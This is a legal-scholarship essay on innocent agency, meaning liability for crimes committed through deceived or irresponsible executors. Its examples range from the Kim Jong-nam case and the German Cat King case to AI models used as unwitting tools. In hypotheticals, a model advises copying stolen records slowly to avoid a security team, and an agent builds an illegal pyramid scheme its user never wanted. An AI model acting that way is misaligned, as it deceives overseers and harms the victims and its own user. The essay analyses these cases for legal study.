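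American legislatures have written the rule into statutes whose wording affects whom they cover. Section 2.06(2)(a) of the *Model Penal Code* makes someone accountable for another's conduct if he has "the kind of culpability that is sufficient for the commission of the offense" and "causes an innocent or irresponsible person to engage in such conduct". The federal provision, section 2(b) of Title 18, treats a person as a principal if he "willfully causes" an act that would have been a federal offence had he "or another" carried it out directly.

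The federal provision is easier to apply to a director who uses a model, because only the Code's rule requires the executor to be a "person".

They also differ on the state of mind required. The Code requires the same state of mind as the offence itself, so a person who recklessly causes an innocent executor to carry out an offence can be guilty if recklessness is enough for that offence. Section 2(b) uses the word "willfully", and federal courts have disagreed about how much that adds to what the offence requires.

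In *United States v. Curran* (1994), a businessman had his employees donate to political campaigns and secretly reimbursed them. The campaign treasurers then unknowingly reported false donor names. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, set aside his conviction for causing the false reports because the trial judge had not told the jury that the defendant had to know of the treasurers' duty to report and know that his own conduct was unlawful. For other kinds of offence, courts have generally required only the state of mind for the underlying offence and an intention to cause the act. A director who invents a client's permission would probably be found guilty under either approach, because the lie shows she knew she needed permission and did not have it.

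*United States v. Ruffin* (1979) shows how far section 2(b) can reach. Ruffin took part in a scheme to obtain money from a federally funded anti-poverty agency. The relevant statute applied only to people connected with such agencies, and the prosecution did not treat Ruffin as one of them. The statute did cover an agency official, but the jury acquitted the official. Neither had both the legal status and the guilty mind that the offence required. The Second Circuit still upheld Ruffin's conviction because he had wilfully caused the official to do what the statute prohibited.

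The words "or another" make this possible. Congress added them in 1951, three years after it enacted section 2(b). The earlier version covered only acts that would have been an offence if the defendant had done them himself, so an outsider could have argued that he personally could never have committed the offence.

### Why a deceived person's act does not break the chain

Kadish's 1985 article *Complicity, Cause and Blame* sets out the theory that the D.C. commission followed. It begins with how people ordinarily talk about causes. If a man pushes a boulder down a hill and it crushes a car, people say he caused the damage, because the boulder only followed physical laws. If he persuades his neighbour to crush the car, people say the neighbour chose to do it. They may blame the persuader as well, but they do not think his words caused the neighbour's decision in the way that the push caused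 the boulder to roll.

Criminal law generally does not treat one person as the cause of another's free and informed decision. In *R v Kennedy* (2007), a man prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to another adult, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords held that the first man was not guilty of manslaughter, because the other had freely chosen to inject what he knew was heroin.

If causation were the only basis of guilt, a person who hired a killer would escape, because the killer's choice would break the chain of causation. Kadish argued that the law of complicity exists to deal with such cases. It makes the hirer guilty for intentionally influencing or helping the killer's choice, without requiring proof that he caused it. But when the person who carries out the crime does not know what he is doing, there is no longer a reason to treat his choice as a break. The nurse who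 gives a baby poison believing it is medicine has not chosen to poison anyone. The law can therefore treat her conduct as a consequence of the mother's act, which makes the mother guilty as a principal on ordinary grounds of causation.

One might object that the difference between choosing and being caused to act is artificial, because a hired killer can be as predictable as a deceived nurse. Kadish answered that the law follows how people hold one another responsible, which does not depend on settling whether human behaviour is free. A more practical problem is that ignorance comes in degrees. A courier may know nothing, or may have a suspicion that he puts out of his mind, and the theory sets no threshold for how much he must know before his decision counts as his own.

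In the High Court of Australia's decision, the person who completed the drug delivery was a police officer who knew a great deal about it. In October 1999, Anthony Pinkstone sent a box by air freight from Sydney to Perth, with 725 grams of methylamphetamine in a safe inside it. Police had him under surveillance, and at Perth airport two officers put on airline uniforms with the airline's agreement. One of them handed the box to the man who came to collect it. Pinkstone argued that the police had supplied the drug, so he was guilty only of an attempt, which carried half the maximum sentence.

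Justices McHugh and Gummow agreed with part of Pinkstone's argument. The officer had acted for the police, not for Pinkstone, so the law could not attribute the handover to him, even though he had wanted it to happen. But they upheld his conviction because the statute defined supplying a drug to include sending it. Pinkstone had given the box to the airline, which, as his innocent instrument, had flown it to Perth and unloaded it before the police took any part. Justice Kirby would have substituted a conviction for attempt, because he thought the prosecution had based its case on the handover.

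Something similar could happen to a director. Suppose the developer notices the attack on the freight company, and one of the developer's investigators takes over the session and completes the last transfer by hand to trace who receives the records. The director cannot be guilty of that transfer through the investigator, who knew the truth and acted for a different purpose. She could still be guilty of attempting it, and she would remain guilty of the earlier intrusions, which the model carried out on her instructions.

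Kadish's account also explains why approving an act afterward, as sometimes happened in the espionage campaign, cannot by itself make the director guilty of it. The prosecution has to show that an earlier instruction caused the act.

### Skilled executors who make their own decisions

The cargo cases give little support to a director who argues that the executor was more than an instrument because it planned the work and chose its own methods. Airlines have skills and equipment that the sender of a parcel does not, and they decide which aircraft will carry the parcel and who will load it. But Pinkstone did not dispute that the airline's work counted as his.

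On Kadish's account, responsibility depends on whether the executor knows the facts that make the task criminal. Even a skilled executor can be wrong about those facts. An experienced security tester who breaks into a company under a forged contract may spend a week making difficult technical choices, but only the person who forged the contract decided to enter without permission.

If the tester discovers the forgery and carries on, the tester would become a principal and the forger an accomplice. Baron Alderson, the judge in *R v Bull and Schmidt* (1845), said that a person who does such an act with a guilty intent "is not the agent of any one". The forger would gain little from this, because an accomplice is guilty of the same offence. A director whose model detects that the cover story is false cannot become an accomplice in the same way, because the model cannot be a guilty principal.

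The director must therefore have the mental state that the offence requires. In *Cogan and Leak*, the court looked at what Leak knew about his wife's consent and disregarded what Cogan believed. The same approach can acquit a director. If the freight company's former IT manager honestly believes that his contract is still running and tells a model to test the servers, he does not know that he lacks permission, even if the model's working notes look suspicious.

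### Offences that a person cannot commit through another

Kadish called some acts "nonproxyable", meaning that one person cannot perform them through another. Suppose a single man convinces a married woman that her husband has died, and she marries someone else. She is not guilty of bigamy because she reasonably believed him. He caused the second wedding, but he has not married anyone, so it would be odd to convict him as the bigamist.

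In *Thornton v Mitchell* (1940), a bus conductor signalled to his driver that it was safe to reverse, and the bus hit two pedestrians. The driver was not guilty of careless driving because he had reasonably relied on the signal. The court quashed the conductor's conviction for aiding and abetting because the driver had committed no offence. The conductor could not be the principal either, because he had not been driving.

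In *R v Millward* (1994), the English Court of Appeal upheld an employer's conviction for procuring the offence of causing death by reckless driving, although the employee who drove was not guilty of it. The employer had told him to take a tractor and trailer onto a main road with a badly maintained hitch. The trailer came loose and killed someone. The employee did not know of the defect. The court distinguished the bus case because the driver there had not driven carelessly, whereas the tractor had been on the road in a dangerous state. In effect, a person can be guilty of procuring the external elements of an offence even if nobody else is guilty of the whole offence.

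*Cogan and Leak* fits only part of Kadish's theory. Cogan's mistake about consent explains why his conduct did not break the chain of causation from Leak, but not how Leak could have performed, through Cogan, an act that the law defined in terms of the offender's own body. In *Dusenberry v. Commonwealth* (1980), the Supreme Court of Virginia treated this problem as a complete obstacle and set aside a man's conviction for committing rape through a person he had coerced. *Millward* offers a better basis for Leak's conviction than innocent agency does, because it allows a defendant to be convicted of procuring the act without being treated as having performed it.

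The *Model Penal Code* has a separate rule, section 2.06(5), for defendants who could not legally commit the offence themselves. They can still be guilty through someone for whose conduct they are accountable, unless convicting them would defeat the purpose of the exemption. Under this rule, a husband's exemption from liability for rape would have protected Leak only if it was meant to protect husbands who use other men to commit it.

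For computer crime, the verb in the offence therefore matters. England's Computer Misuse Act 1990 punishes a person who "causes a computer to perform any function" with intent to gain access that he knows is unauthorised. A director who gives a model a target directly causes computers to perform functions when her instruction sets them working, so the prosecution does not need to rely on innocent agency. The American statute uses "accesses", which is less explicit, but the word does not suggest that the offender must act personally.

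Offences limited to people with a particular status are harder to prosecute. Suppose a statute punishes only bank employees for falsifying a bank's records, and an outsider gets a model to alter them. *Ruffin* may not help the prosecution, because the official in that case had the status that Ruffin lacked, whereas a model is not an employee. If no employee took part, the prosecution would probably have to charge the outsider with a different offence, such as fraud or unauthorised access.

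### Changing one's mind too late

The judges in *Saunders and Archer* also said that an adviser is not an accessory to the killing if, before it happens, he tells the intended killer that he has repented and forbids him to go ahead. If the victim is already dead when the order arrives, the adviser's "private repentance" does not help him. The judges were describing an accomplice whose message reaches a killer who then decides to ignore it. An innocent executor doesn't make that decision, because he doesn't know that there is a crime to abandon.

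The Court of Appeal applied a strict version of the withdrawal rule in *R v Becerra and Cooper* (1975). Becerra had given Cooper a knife during a burglary, in case anyone interrupted them. When a neighbour appeared, Becerra said they should go and escaped through a window, and Cooper stabbed the neighbour to death. The court held that Becerra had not effectively withdrawn. Because he had supplied the knife for this situation, the court expected him to do much more to prevent its use.

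In *White v Ridley*, which the High Court of Australia decided in 1978, the defendant had tried to stop a crime he was committing through an unwitting airline. White sent a box with cannabis hidden inside by air from Singapore to Australia. After he arrived in Australia, he began to suspect that he was under surveillance and tried to have the shipment stopped. The attempt failed, and the airline delivered the box. A court convicted him of importing a prohibited drug.

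White had not brought the drug into the country himself, but Justice Gibbs treated him as the principal because the airline was his innocent agent. The harder issue was White's attempt to cancel the shipment. As Justice Kirby later explained in the High Court of Australia's *Pinkstone* decision, the majority upheld the conviction because White had not done everything reasonably necessary to stop the importation.

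Suppose the freight-company director approves copying the customer records at 9:00 p.m. Four minutes later she reads about an arrest in a similar case, loses her nerve and types "stop". The model is running on a rented server and checks for new messages only when it finishes a task. It finishes copying at 9:10 and then reads her message.

Her position is close to White's. The model, like the airline, was still carrying out her original instruction, and nobody had made an informed decision to continue after she changed her mind. She had the criminal intention when she gave the approval that caused the copying. Her lawyer would therefore have a weak argument that the criminal act and intention did not coincide because she no longer wanted the records when the copying finished. Similarly, a person who posts a poisoned cake intending to kill the recipient, then regrets it the next morning, is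 still guilty of murder if the recipient eats it and dies.

She would do better to argue that she had taken every reasonable step. A court would ask what else she could have done in those six minutes. She might have shut down the rented server or cancelled the password that let the model use it, and either could have worked immediately. She could also have telephoned the freight company. That would have exposed her, but this risk does not make a step unreasonable for someone who has started a crime. Users can often stop software in several ways, so a single unanswered message may look like less of an effort than White's attempt to recall a box from another country.

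The result could be different if she had shut down the server at once and the copying had continued only because of a fault she could not have known about. Under the majority's approach in *White v Ridley*, she would have a real argument that the completed copying was no longer her crime. She would still be guilty of the unauthorised access the model had gained before nine o'clock, because stopping a later step does not undo a completed offence.

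The *Model Penal Code* leads to a similar result for different reasons. Its rule on withdrawal covers accomplices who, before the offence, make their help wholly ineffective, warn the police in time or make some other proper effort to prevent the crime. A director who acts through an innocent executor is a principal, so the wording does not cover her. She might rely on the Code's defence for people who voluntarily give up an attempt, but stopping because the risk of detection has increased does not count as voluntary. The director who stopped after reading about an arrest would therefore not have this defence, even if her message had arrived in time.

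## The killing of Kim Jong-nam and the liability of deceived participants

Courts usually consider what a deceived person knew when deciding whether the deceiver is guilty. After Kim Jong-nam was killed at Kuala Lumpur airport in 2017, however, the police held only the two women accused of carrying out the killing. Both faced a mandatory death sentence for murder unless they could raise a real doubt that they had known what they were doing.

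Kim Jong-nam was the elder half-brother of North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, and had lived abroad for years. At about 9 a.m. on 13 February 2017, Doan Thi Huong, from Vietnam, clasped her hands over his face from behind in the departure hall. Prosecutors said that Siti Aisyah, from Indonesia, attacked him at the same time. The liquid on their hands was VX, a banned nerve agent, and Kim died within two hours. Prosecutors themselves said that four North Korean men had recruited and trained the women and supplied the poison, according to Euronews' *Trial to proceed for women accused of assassinating Kim Jong Un's brother* (2018). The men left Malaysia that morning. Both women said they thought they were taking part in a television prank.

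The four men would be guilty of murder whether or not the two women knew about the poison, so the women's knowledge mattered mainly to their own liability. If the women were telling the truth, the men killed Kim through innocent agents. If the women knew, they were murderers themselves and the men shared their guilt.

### The evidence of what the women knew

The prosecution relied heavily on airport security footage. SBS's *Kim Jong Nam assassination* describes a video, recorded two days before the killing, in which Doan ran up behind another person at the airport, wiped his face, clasped her hands and bowed slightly. Police called this a practice run. The chief investigator testified that Doan was more "aggressive" with Kim and, according to The Korea Herald, that she did not apologise to him as she had to the earlier target. After the attack she walked quickly to a washroom one floor below,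 holding her palms away from her body. She came out just over a minute later, looking more relaxed. Other witnesses said that tests had found VX on both women's clothing and on Doan's fingernail clippings, and that VX, an oily liquid, could be washed off.

Doan's lawyers argued that the men had hired her as an actress. They showed Hanoi airport footage dated 2 February 2017, in which she apparently touched a Vietnamese government employee's face from behind and walked away within seconds. They also showed two prank videos from 2016, and the producer said he had paid her about $13 for each, according to BenarNews' *Video Shows Kim Murder Suspect Playing Prank in Hanoi, Defense Says*.

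The practice run is weak evidence that Doan knew about the poison. Organisers who want an attack to succeed will rehearse it whether or not the people carrying it out know it is an attack. The rehearsals may also have helped deceive her, because each one left a stranger unharmed and gave her reason to expect the same next time.

Her conduct afterwards is harder to explain, because a person with harmless lotion on her hands has little reason to hold them away from her clothes. But the liquid may simply have felt unpleasant, or the men may have told her to wash it off. Her lawyers also pointed out that she seemed to touch her hair before she reached the washroom, which someone who knew she had nerve agent on her fingers would be unlikely to do.

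The evidence against Aisyah was weaker. The video showed a blurred figure running away, which a police officer identified as her. Her lawyers disputed the identification and whether the footage established what she had done to Kim, according to SABC News.

### The finding of a case to answer

In August 2018 Justice Azmi Ariffin ruled that the prosecution had made out a prima facie case against both women. In Malaysian procedure, a prima facie case requires credible evidence on every element of the offence, enough to justify a conviction if the defence does not answer it. He inferred a "well-planned conspiracy" between the women and the four men.

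He inferred their intent to kill partly from the targeting of Kim's eyes, where VX would penetrate faster. He had no doubt that they had rushed to washrooms, on different floors, to clean off the poison. Bernama's *Kim Jong-nam murder* (2018) reports that he thought they feared arrest if the victim saw them. He rejected the prank explanation at that stage. Lim (2018), in *Jong-nam murder accused must enter defence*, quotes his reasons, including that nobody had explained the joke to the target or shown him hidden cameras.

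Aiming for the eyes is not strong evidence by itself, because it shows an intent to kill only if the women knew the liquid was deadly. A woman told to smear lotion over a man's face might make the same movement. The missing film crew is better evidence, because Doan could see that nobody came forward. However, she had also walked straight off in the Hanoi footage, so she may have been used to pranks that ended that way.

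The judge said it was up to the women to explain their conduct. Neither testified, because the prosecutions ended before the defence presented its case.

### The discharge and the plea

On 11 March 2019 prosecutors withdrew the murder charge against Aisyah without giving a reason. The judge granted her a discharge not amounting to acquittal (The Borneo Post, *Siti Aisyah given discharge not amounting to acquittal in Jong-nam's murder case*, 2019), which left prosecutors free to charge her again. He refused a full acquittal because he had already found a prima facie case. Malaysiakini's *Siti Aisyah withdraws full acquittal appeal in Jong-nam murder charge* reports that she dropped her appeal against that refusal after the attorney general promised in court to take no further action against her.

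Prosecutors rejected the same request from Doan but offered her a lesser charge. On 1 April she pleaded guilty to voluntarily causing hurt by dangerous means, under section 324 of the Malaysian Penal Code. The maximum prison term was ten years, and the judge sentenced her to three years and four months from the date of her arrest, according to BenarNews' *Malaysia* (2019). Prisoners in Malaysia could have their sentences cut by a third, and DW reported her release on Friday 3 May.

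Doan's plea does not fit easily with the prank story. Under the Penal Code, a person voluntarily causes hurt if she intends to cause bodily pain, disease or infirmity, or knows that she is likely to. Doan therefore formally admitted more than playing a joke, although her lawyers still maintained that she had not known what the substance was. The admission and the lawyers' claim could both be true if she expected the liquid to sting. She would then be guilty of a lesser offence, like the man who mistook cyanide for a laxative, and the men who supplied the VX could be guilty of murder through her.

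She may also have admitted something untrue. She had a strong reason to plead guilty whatever she knew, because she could then expect release in about a month, and otherwise she faced a trial that could end in a death sentence.

Diplomacy also affected the outcome. Indonesia said that its lobbying had secured Aisyah's release, and the attorney general wrote to Indonesia's law minister that he had considered "the good relations" between their countries. The Lowy Institute's *Making a murderer* reports this letter and adds that the prosecutor offered Doan the lesser charge after pleas from the Vietnamese government. The case against Aisyah was also weaker, which may have contributed to the difference in outcomes.

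No court decided whether either woman was an innocent agent. Aisyah was discharged without being cleared, and the August 2018 ruling had not convicted her. Doan was convicted of causing hurt, which left open whether she had known that the liquid could kill. A trial of the four men might have produced better evidence. The chief investigator agreed under cross-examination that the men should have been in the dock.

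### Couriers who carry hidden drugs

Courts hear similar claims of ignorance from people who carry drugs across borders. In December 2014 customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport found more than a kilogram of methamphetamine hidden in a bag belonging to Maria Exposto, an Australian grandmother who was changing planes. She said she had travelled to Shanghai for a man she had met online, who claimed to be an American soldier, and that a stranger there had asked her to take the bag to Australia. Her lawyers stressed that she had offered the bag for inspection herself. The trial judge believed her, but the Court of Appeal did not and sentenced her to death in 2018. Malaysia's highest court acquitted her the following year.

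An American jury rejected the claim of ignorance in *Diaz v. United States*. Delilah Diaz had driven across the Mexican border with 54 pounds of methamphetamine hidden in the car. She said the car was her boyfriend's and that she knew nothing about the drugs, but she did not know his phone number or where he lived. In 2024, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that an expert could testify that most couriers know they are carrying drugs, as long as he did not give an opinion on whether Diaz herself knew.

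The hiding place can also count against a courier, because it is hard to think of a lawful delivery that would need to be hidden in someone's underwear. In June 2026, Viet Nam News' *South Korean tourists jailed 20 years each for smuggling ketamine* reported on three young people who had accepted what they understood to be a routine courier job. Officers caught them at the departure gate with ketamine sewn into their underwear.

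A courier's claim not to have known about the drugs is more believable if there was an innocent reason for the journey, the drugs were hidden somewhere the courier would not normally look, and the courier was open at the checkpoint. It is less believable if the pay was unusually high or the courier is vague about who provided the bag or car. Doan had some evidence of an innocent reason, since she had appeared in real prank videos. Unlike a courier who could have opened the bag, she would probably have learned little by looking at the liquid.

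### Workers hired by an AI agent

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Joshua Krook considers what happens when an AI agent does the recruiting. The agent could use ordinary labour platforms such as Fiverr and Upwork, or RentAHuman, a site where agents hire people for physical tasks. On RentAHuman, one agent sought someone to stand outside a club in Barcelona at 7:30 p.m. and hand a cold Pepsi to a man called David. The job was presumably harmless, but a worker could not easily have told whether it was part of a crime.

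Krook gives a terrorist attack as an example of a criminal plan. The agent hires one person to buy fertiliser, another to buy a backpack and a third to rent storage space. Others find out where a major sporting event will take place and buy tickets. Each job is lawful, and someone who saw only one would not know about the attack.

He works through five scenarios:

- **A misaligned agent.** A user asks an agent to "make me lots of money", and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme that the user never wanted.
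- **A criminal user.** A user wants to rob a bank, and the agent hires people to rent and drive a van and to teach him to shoot and pick locks.
- **An unknown user.** The person giving the instructions has hidden their identity, so nobody can establish what they intended.
- **A group of users.** Several people give the agent instructions, and it is unclear which of them caused the crime.
- **A chain of agents.** The user's agent recruits other agents, which hire people who know only their own part of the plan.

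In all five, Krook concludes that the hired worker's liability depends on knowledge, and he adds that deliberately asking no questions may count as knowledge. He relies on *Johnson v Youden* (1950), in which Lord Goddard said that a helper must know the "essential matters" that make up the offence. A builder had sold a house for more than the legal maximum price, and the three partners in his firm of solicitors were charged with aiding him. Two did not know about the extra payment and were not guilty. The third was guilty because he learned of it before the sale was complete and carried on, even though he had accepted the builder's explanation and had not realised that the payment was illegal. Being wrong about the law therefore does not protect a worker who knows what the job involves.

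Krook counts 20 possible outcomes for the user, agent, developer and worker across the scenarios. Someone is clearly liable in only one, the case of the criminal user, while ten depend on matters such as knowledge or negligence and nine lead to no liability. He takes this as evidence of a serious gap in the law. The count exaggerates the gap, because five of the nine concern the AI agent, which cannot be convicted in any scenario. It also includes an innocent worker's acquittal as part of the gap, even when the user who planned the robbery is guilty. The pyramid scheme is a better example of a gap, because nobody may be guilty in that scenario.

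Krook's point about unknown users is more persuasive. If the police can identify only the worker, they have a strong incentive to find a way to hold the worker responsible. The women in Kuala Lumpur were in much the same position. Krook also proposes strict liability, meaning liability without proof of a guilty mind, for users and workers where the risk is common knowledge. This would make people more careful about accepting strange jobs. But if such a rule had covered prank work at airports, a court could have convicted Doan even if she had been completely deceived.

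Two of Krook's statements about English law are wrong. He writes that Cogan, the man Leak used, was not charged, but a jury convicted Cogan and the Court of Appeal later cleared him. A worker who makes an honest mistake may therefore be cleared only after a trial and an appeal. Krook also cites *Chan Wing-siu v The Queen* (1985) for the rule that someone who joins in one crime is liable for a further crime he foresaw as possible. The UK Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *R v Jogee* (2016), and foresight is now only evidence of intent.

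### A chain with two deceived executors

A director could deceive a human worker and a model at the same time. Suppose the freight-company director hires a recent graduate to supervise the model overnight at an ordinary wage. She gives him a forged letter from the company authorising a security test and includes a copy in the model's instructions. He has already worked two nights for her on servers she had rented for practice. At 10:00 p.m. he approves using a weakness in the login page, and at 11:30 p.m. he approves using an administrator's password.

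The graduate has the same defence as any tester fooled by a forged contract, and the model cannot be guilty either, so the director is the principal for both steps. She commits the crime through two innocent agents, much as Catherine Michael's laudanum passed through a nurse and a five-year-old child. Hiring the graduate even makes her easier to convict under the *Model Penal Code*, because he is certainly a "person".

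At 1:00 a.m. the model displays a plan for copying the customer records. The plan notes that the manager who supposedly signed the letter is not in the company's staff directory, and it recommends copying slowly to avoid the security team's attention. The graduate becomes uneasy and calls the director, who says that the manager is new and that a good test has to be realistic.

If he believes her and approves the plan, he is still innocent, even though a more careful person would have called the freight company, because carelessness is not knowledge. If he strongly suspects that she is lying and avoids calling the company because he does not want to hear the answer, many courts would treat him as knowing the truth. He would then be guilty of the copying as a principal, because he used the model to do it, and the director would be his accomplice in that step. If he tells her that he has guessed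 the truth and they agree to continue, prosecutors could charge both with conspiracy. In the United States, they could not have brought that charge while the director's only helpers were a deceived man and a model.

His suspicion at 1:00 a.m. does not make him guilty of the two earlier steps, for which the director remains the principal. Prosecutors would therefore need to prove when he stopped believing her. The record of what the model displayed and when he approved it would be better evidence of this than the expressions the Malaysian judge saw in security footage. If he deleted that record as soon as the copying finished, a court might view the deletion much as the judge viewed Doan's visit to the washroom. He could answer that the director had told him to delete it after every test.

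He might also discover the truth after approving the plan, while the model is still copying. In *R v Miller* (1983), a man fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had started the fire and so had a duty to take reasonable steps once he noticed it. An English court might apply similar reasoning to an operator who could stop the copying but lets it finish, though this is uncertain because *Miller* concerned damage by fire and this case concerns access to data.

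If the graduate stops the model as soon as he learns the truth, he has a good argument that he committed no offence. If the director then logged in and approved the rest of the copying herself, she would be acting through the model alone for that part, and the Code's word "person" would again be an obstacle for the prosecutor.

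## The German Cat King case and whether a model is "another person"

In English and American law, a deceived executor who learns the truth and carries on generally becomes the principal, and the deceiver becomes an accomplice. Germany's highest criminal court has gone further and convicted the deceivers as perpetrators even though the executor was guilty too. The executor was a policeman who stabbed a woman in her flower shop because he believed a supernatural being had demanded her death.

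### The attack in the flower shop

*Anmerkung zu BGHSt. 35, 347 („Katzenkönig-Fall“)* (Kretschmer, 2020) reprints the facts from the judgment, which uses initials for everyone involved. A woman, H, lived with two men, P and R. H and P first convinced R, who was easily influenced, that pimps and gangsters were threatening H and that he had to protect her. They then used acting tricks, pretended clairvoyance and mystical rituals to make him believe in the Cat King, a being that had embodied evil for thousands of years and threatened the world. On their orders, R passed tests of courage, had himself baptised as a Catholic and swore eternal loyalty to H. At this stage, H and P were deceiving him for their own amusement.

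In mid-1986 H learned that her former boyfriend had married A. Out of hatred and jealousy, she decided to have R kill A, and P tacitly agreed. H told R that the Cat King demanded A as a human sacrifice because of R's many mistakes, and would otherwise destroy millions of people. R understood that killing A would be murder and objected that the Bible forbade it. H and P replied that the prohibition did not apply to a divine mission.

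Late on 30 July 1986, R went to A's shop, pretending he wanted to buy roses, and stabbed her from behind with a knife that P had given him. He fled when other people came to help her. He expected her to die, but she survived. The trial court sentenced H and P to life imprisonment for attempted murder. It sentenced R to nine years and ordered him confined in a psychiatric hospital. The Federal Court of Justice decided the appeal on 15 September 1988.

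The court first had to explain why R was guilty. German law sometimes allows a person to commit what would otherwise be an offence to avert a danger. R mistakenly believed there was a danger, and such a belief can be a defence if the act would have been lawful had the danger been real. But German law does not allow anyone to kill an innocent person to save others, however many, so the stabbing would have been a crime even if the Cat King had existed.

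R's mistake was therefore about the law, and in Germany such a mistake excuses a defendant only if he could not have avoided it. According to Hefendehl's lecture notes for students in Freiburg, *Täterschaftliche Tatbegehung (Teil 3)*, the court thought R could have avoided it because he was a police officer and could have asked someone he trusted, such as a clergyman. Hefendehl gives R's offence as attempted manslaughter, while Kretschmer's account suggests attempted murder, but both treat him as guilty.

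Kretschmer points out that if the Cat King had demanded the destruction of a painting, R would have had a good defence on the court's reasoning, because people may damage property to save lives. Kretschmer thinks this is absurd and that courts should give superstition no legal effect. For ordinary lies, however, the distinction makes sense. A security tester who believes that the freight company has hired him believes facts that would make his work lawful. If the director tells him instead that the company is secretly poisoning a river, he may feel justified in breaking into its servers, but he knows that he has no permission, so the lie gives him only a reason to commit the offence.

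### Control over the act

Section 25 of the German Criminal Code covers anyone who commits an offence "himself or through another", as translated in the University of Nottingham's *Individual criminal responsibility*. Committing an offence through another is called indirect perpetration. A person who merely persuades someone else to commit an offence is an instigator under section 26. Sinn, a professor of criminal law at Osnabrück, notes that the drafters deliberately left the forms of indirect perpetration undefined because they thought legal research was not yet advanced enough to describe them.

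German courts decide who is a perpetrator largely by asking who controlled the act (*Tatherrschaft*). Someone who acts through another person often gets this control by threatening that person or by knowing something they do not. *Grundfälle zur mittelbaren Täterschaft, § 25 I Alt. 2 StGB* (Koch 2008) surveys the cases of superior knowledge. In the Sirius case of 1983, a man convinced a young woman that he came from the star Sirius and that she would wake in a new body after her old one died. She took out life insurance in his favour and dropped a hairdryer into her bath, while he gave her instructions in about ten telephone calls over three hours. She survived. The Federal Court upheld his conviction for attempted murder because he knew, and she did not, that the plan would simply have killed her.

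R's position was different because he knew he was killing someone. Many German scholars hold that a person who is fully responsible for an offence cannot also be somebody else's tool. On this view, known as the responsibility principle, H and P were only instigators.

The court disagreed. If R could not have avoided his mistake, H and P would undoubtedly have been indirect perpetrators. The court saw no reason why their control was weaker because R could have found out the truth but had not. It considered the kind of mistake and how strongly H and P had influenced him. It held that someone who deliberately causes another person's mistake and uses it to trigger and steer a crime is an indirect perpetrator, even if the mistaken person is also guilty.

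Kretschmer prefers the responsibility principle because assessing influence case by case makes outcomes hard to predict. A teaching handout from Universität Tübingen (2025) records the usual reply, that the law already treats several people as sharing control when they commit a crime jointly. Kretschmer answers that joint perpetrators are equals, whereas indirect perpetration depends on one person being subordinate to another. That is a fair objection to the comparison, but it does not help H and P much, because R was plainly subordinate to them, whatever his own guilt.

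This dispute usually makes little practical difference, because an instigator faces the same range of sentences as a perpetrator. It mattered for H and P because, under German law, an intentional killing is murder only if certain features are present, such as treachery or base motives. R had attacked treacherously, but there was no proof that H and P had intended him to attack that way. As perpetrators, they were guilty of attempted murder because of their own base motives. Kretschmer explains that, under the court's approach to accomplices, they would have been liable as instigators only in connection with manslaughter.

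Deceiving someone into committing a crime does not always make the deceiver a perpetrator. In one of Hefendehl's examples, a man persuades a husband to beat up a third man by falsely telling him that the third man is sleeping with his wife. The husband knows what he is doing to his victim, so he is the perpetrator and the liar is an instigator. Scholars disagree about lies that conceal how serious the harm will be. Suppose a supplier falsely tells someone that a substance will cause a few hours of stomach pain. That person believes the lie and slips the substance into a drink, and it causes days of cramps. A minority of scholars would treat the supplier as an indirect perpetrator.

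The content of the lie matters this much only because a human who is deceived into acting may still be responsible for what he does. If the freight-company director tells a human tester the story about the river, the tester is guilty and she is his instigator. She can only be a perpetrator if she tells a model the same story, because then no one else is guilty.

### Guards, children and the limits of control

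In BGH (1994), the Federal Court extended indirect perpetration to leaders whose subordinates had not been deceived. The defendants were members of East Germany's National Defence Council, which was responsible for the orders to stop people from escaping across the border, if necessary by killing them. The court held that the defendants had committed the killings through the border guards, whether or not the guards were fully responsible. The defendants had used an organisation in which their orders led almost automatically to the killings.

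Kretschmer lists the conditions that scholars usually attach to this rule, including a power to command, interchangeable executors and an organisation operating outside the law. If one guard refused to shoot, another would take his place. A director has a similar advantage over a model, because she can open a new session and try again if it refuses. But courts needed the rule for cases in which a leader's subordinates might be guilty themselves, which a model cannot be.

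A later decision from 13 September 2023 is a better guide to the limits of control. In that case, which Eisele (2024) discusses in *Strafrecht AT*, a man urged a boy to kill the boy's mother, who was living in a women's refuge, but the boy did not do it. The Federal Court held that an adult who gets a child to commit an offence is an indirect perpetrator only if the adult actually steers events. The child's legal incapacity is not enough to establish this.

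If courts treated models like children, a prosecutor would have to prove that the director had real control over what the model did. That would be easy in the freight-company case, because the director chose the target and approved each stage. It would be harder if the director had given the model a vague suggestion and not checked on the model again.

The decision also deals with when an attempt begins. According to Eisele, an indirect perpetrator has begun the attempt once he has finished influencing the executor and lets him go, believing the executor will act soon. Suppose a man tells a model to delete a competitor's records immediately. Under this rule, he attempts the deletion when he sends the instruction, even if the model then fails to connect. If he has required the model to get his approval just before deleting, he probably does not begin the attempt until he gives it.

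### Crimes "through another person" in international law

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, avoids the German dispute over guilty executors. Article 25(3)(a) covers anyone who commits a crime "through another person, regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible" (reproduced in the University of Nottingham's *Criminal responsibility of legal persons*). A commander who commits a crime through a soldier can therefore be a perpetrator whether the soldier was deceived or willing. Coco explains that the theory behind indirect perpetration came from the German idea of the "man behind".

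The clause removes the need for the executor to be guilty, but the executor must still be "another person", and nothing in the wording suggests that a machine would qualify. A prosecutor might argue that the clause covers an AI system because such a system is never criminally responsible. Article 22 requires judges to interpret the definitions of crimes strictly and forbids them to extend those definitions by analogy. A defence lawyer would argue that the same caution should apply to the rules on who commits a crime.

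Section 25 of the German code leaves slightly more room to count a model as "another", because the German words for "through another" do not include the noun "person". However, the standard description of this other, which Kretschmer uses, is a human tool, and the German constitution prohibits courts from extending criminal statutes by analogy to a defendant's disadvantage. A German prosecutor who argued that a model was "another" would be taking a risk, and could charge the director more simply for most offences.

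### Innocent agent or instrument

The proposal to treat an AI system as an innocent agent is best known from the work of Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli criminal-law scholar. Hallevy (2010), in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, set out three models of liability, which Bar News' *Machina Sapiens Criminalis* counts among the more influential ideas in the field:

- **Perpetration via another.** The system is like a child or a person with a severe mental illness, and whoever uses it to commit an offence is the perpetrator. This could be the programmer or the user.
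- **Natural and probable consequence.** The programmer or user did not intend the offence but should have foreseen it as a likely result of what they were doing.
- **Direct liability.** The system itself is guilty if it meets both the external and the mental requirements of the offence.

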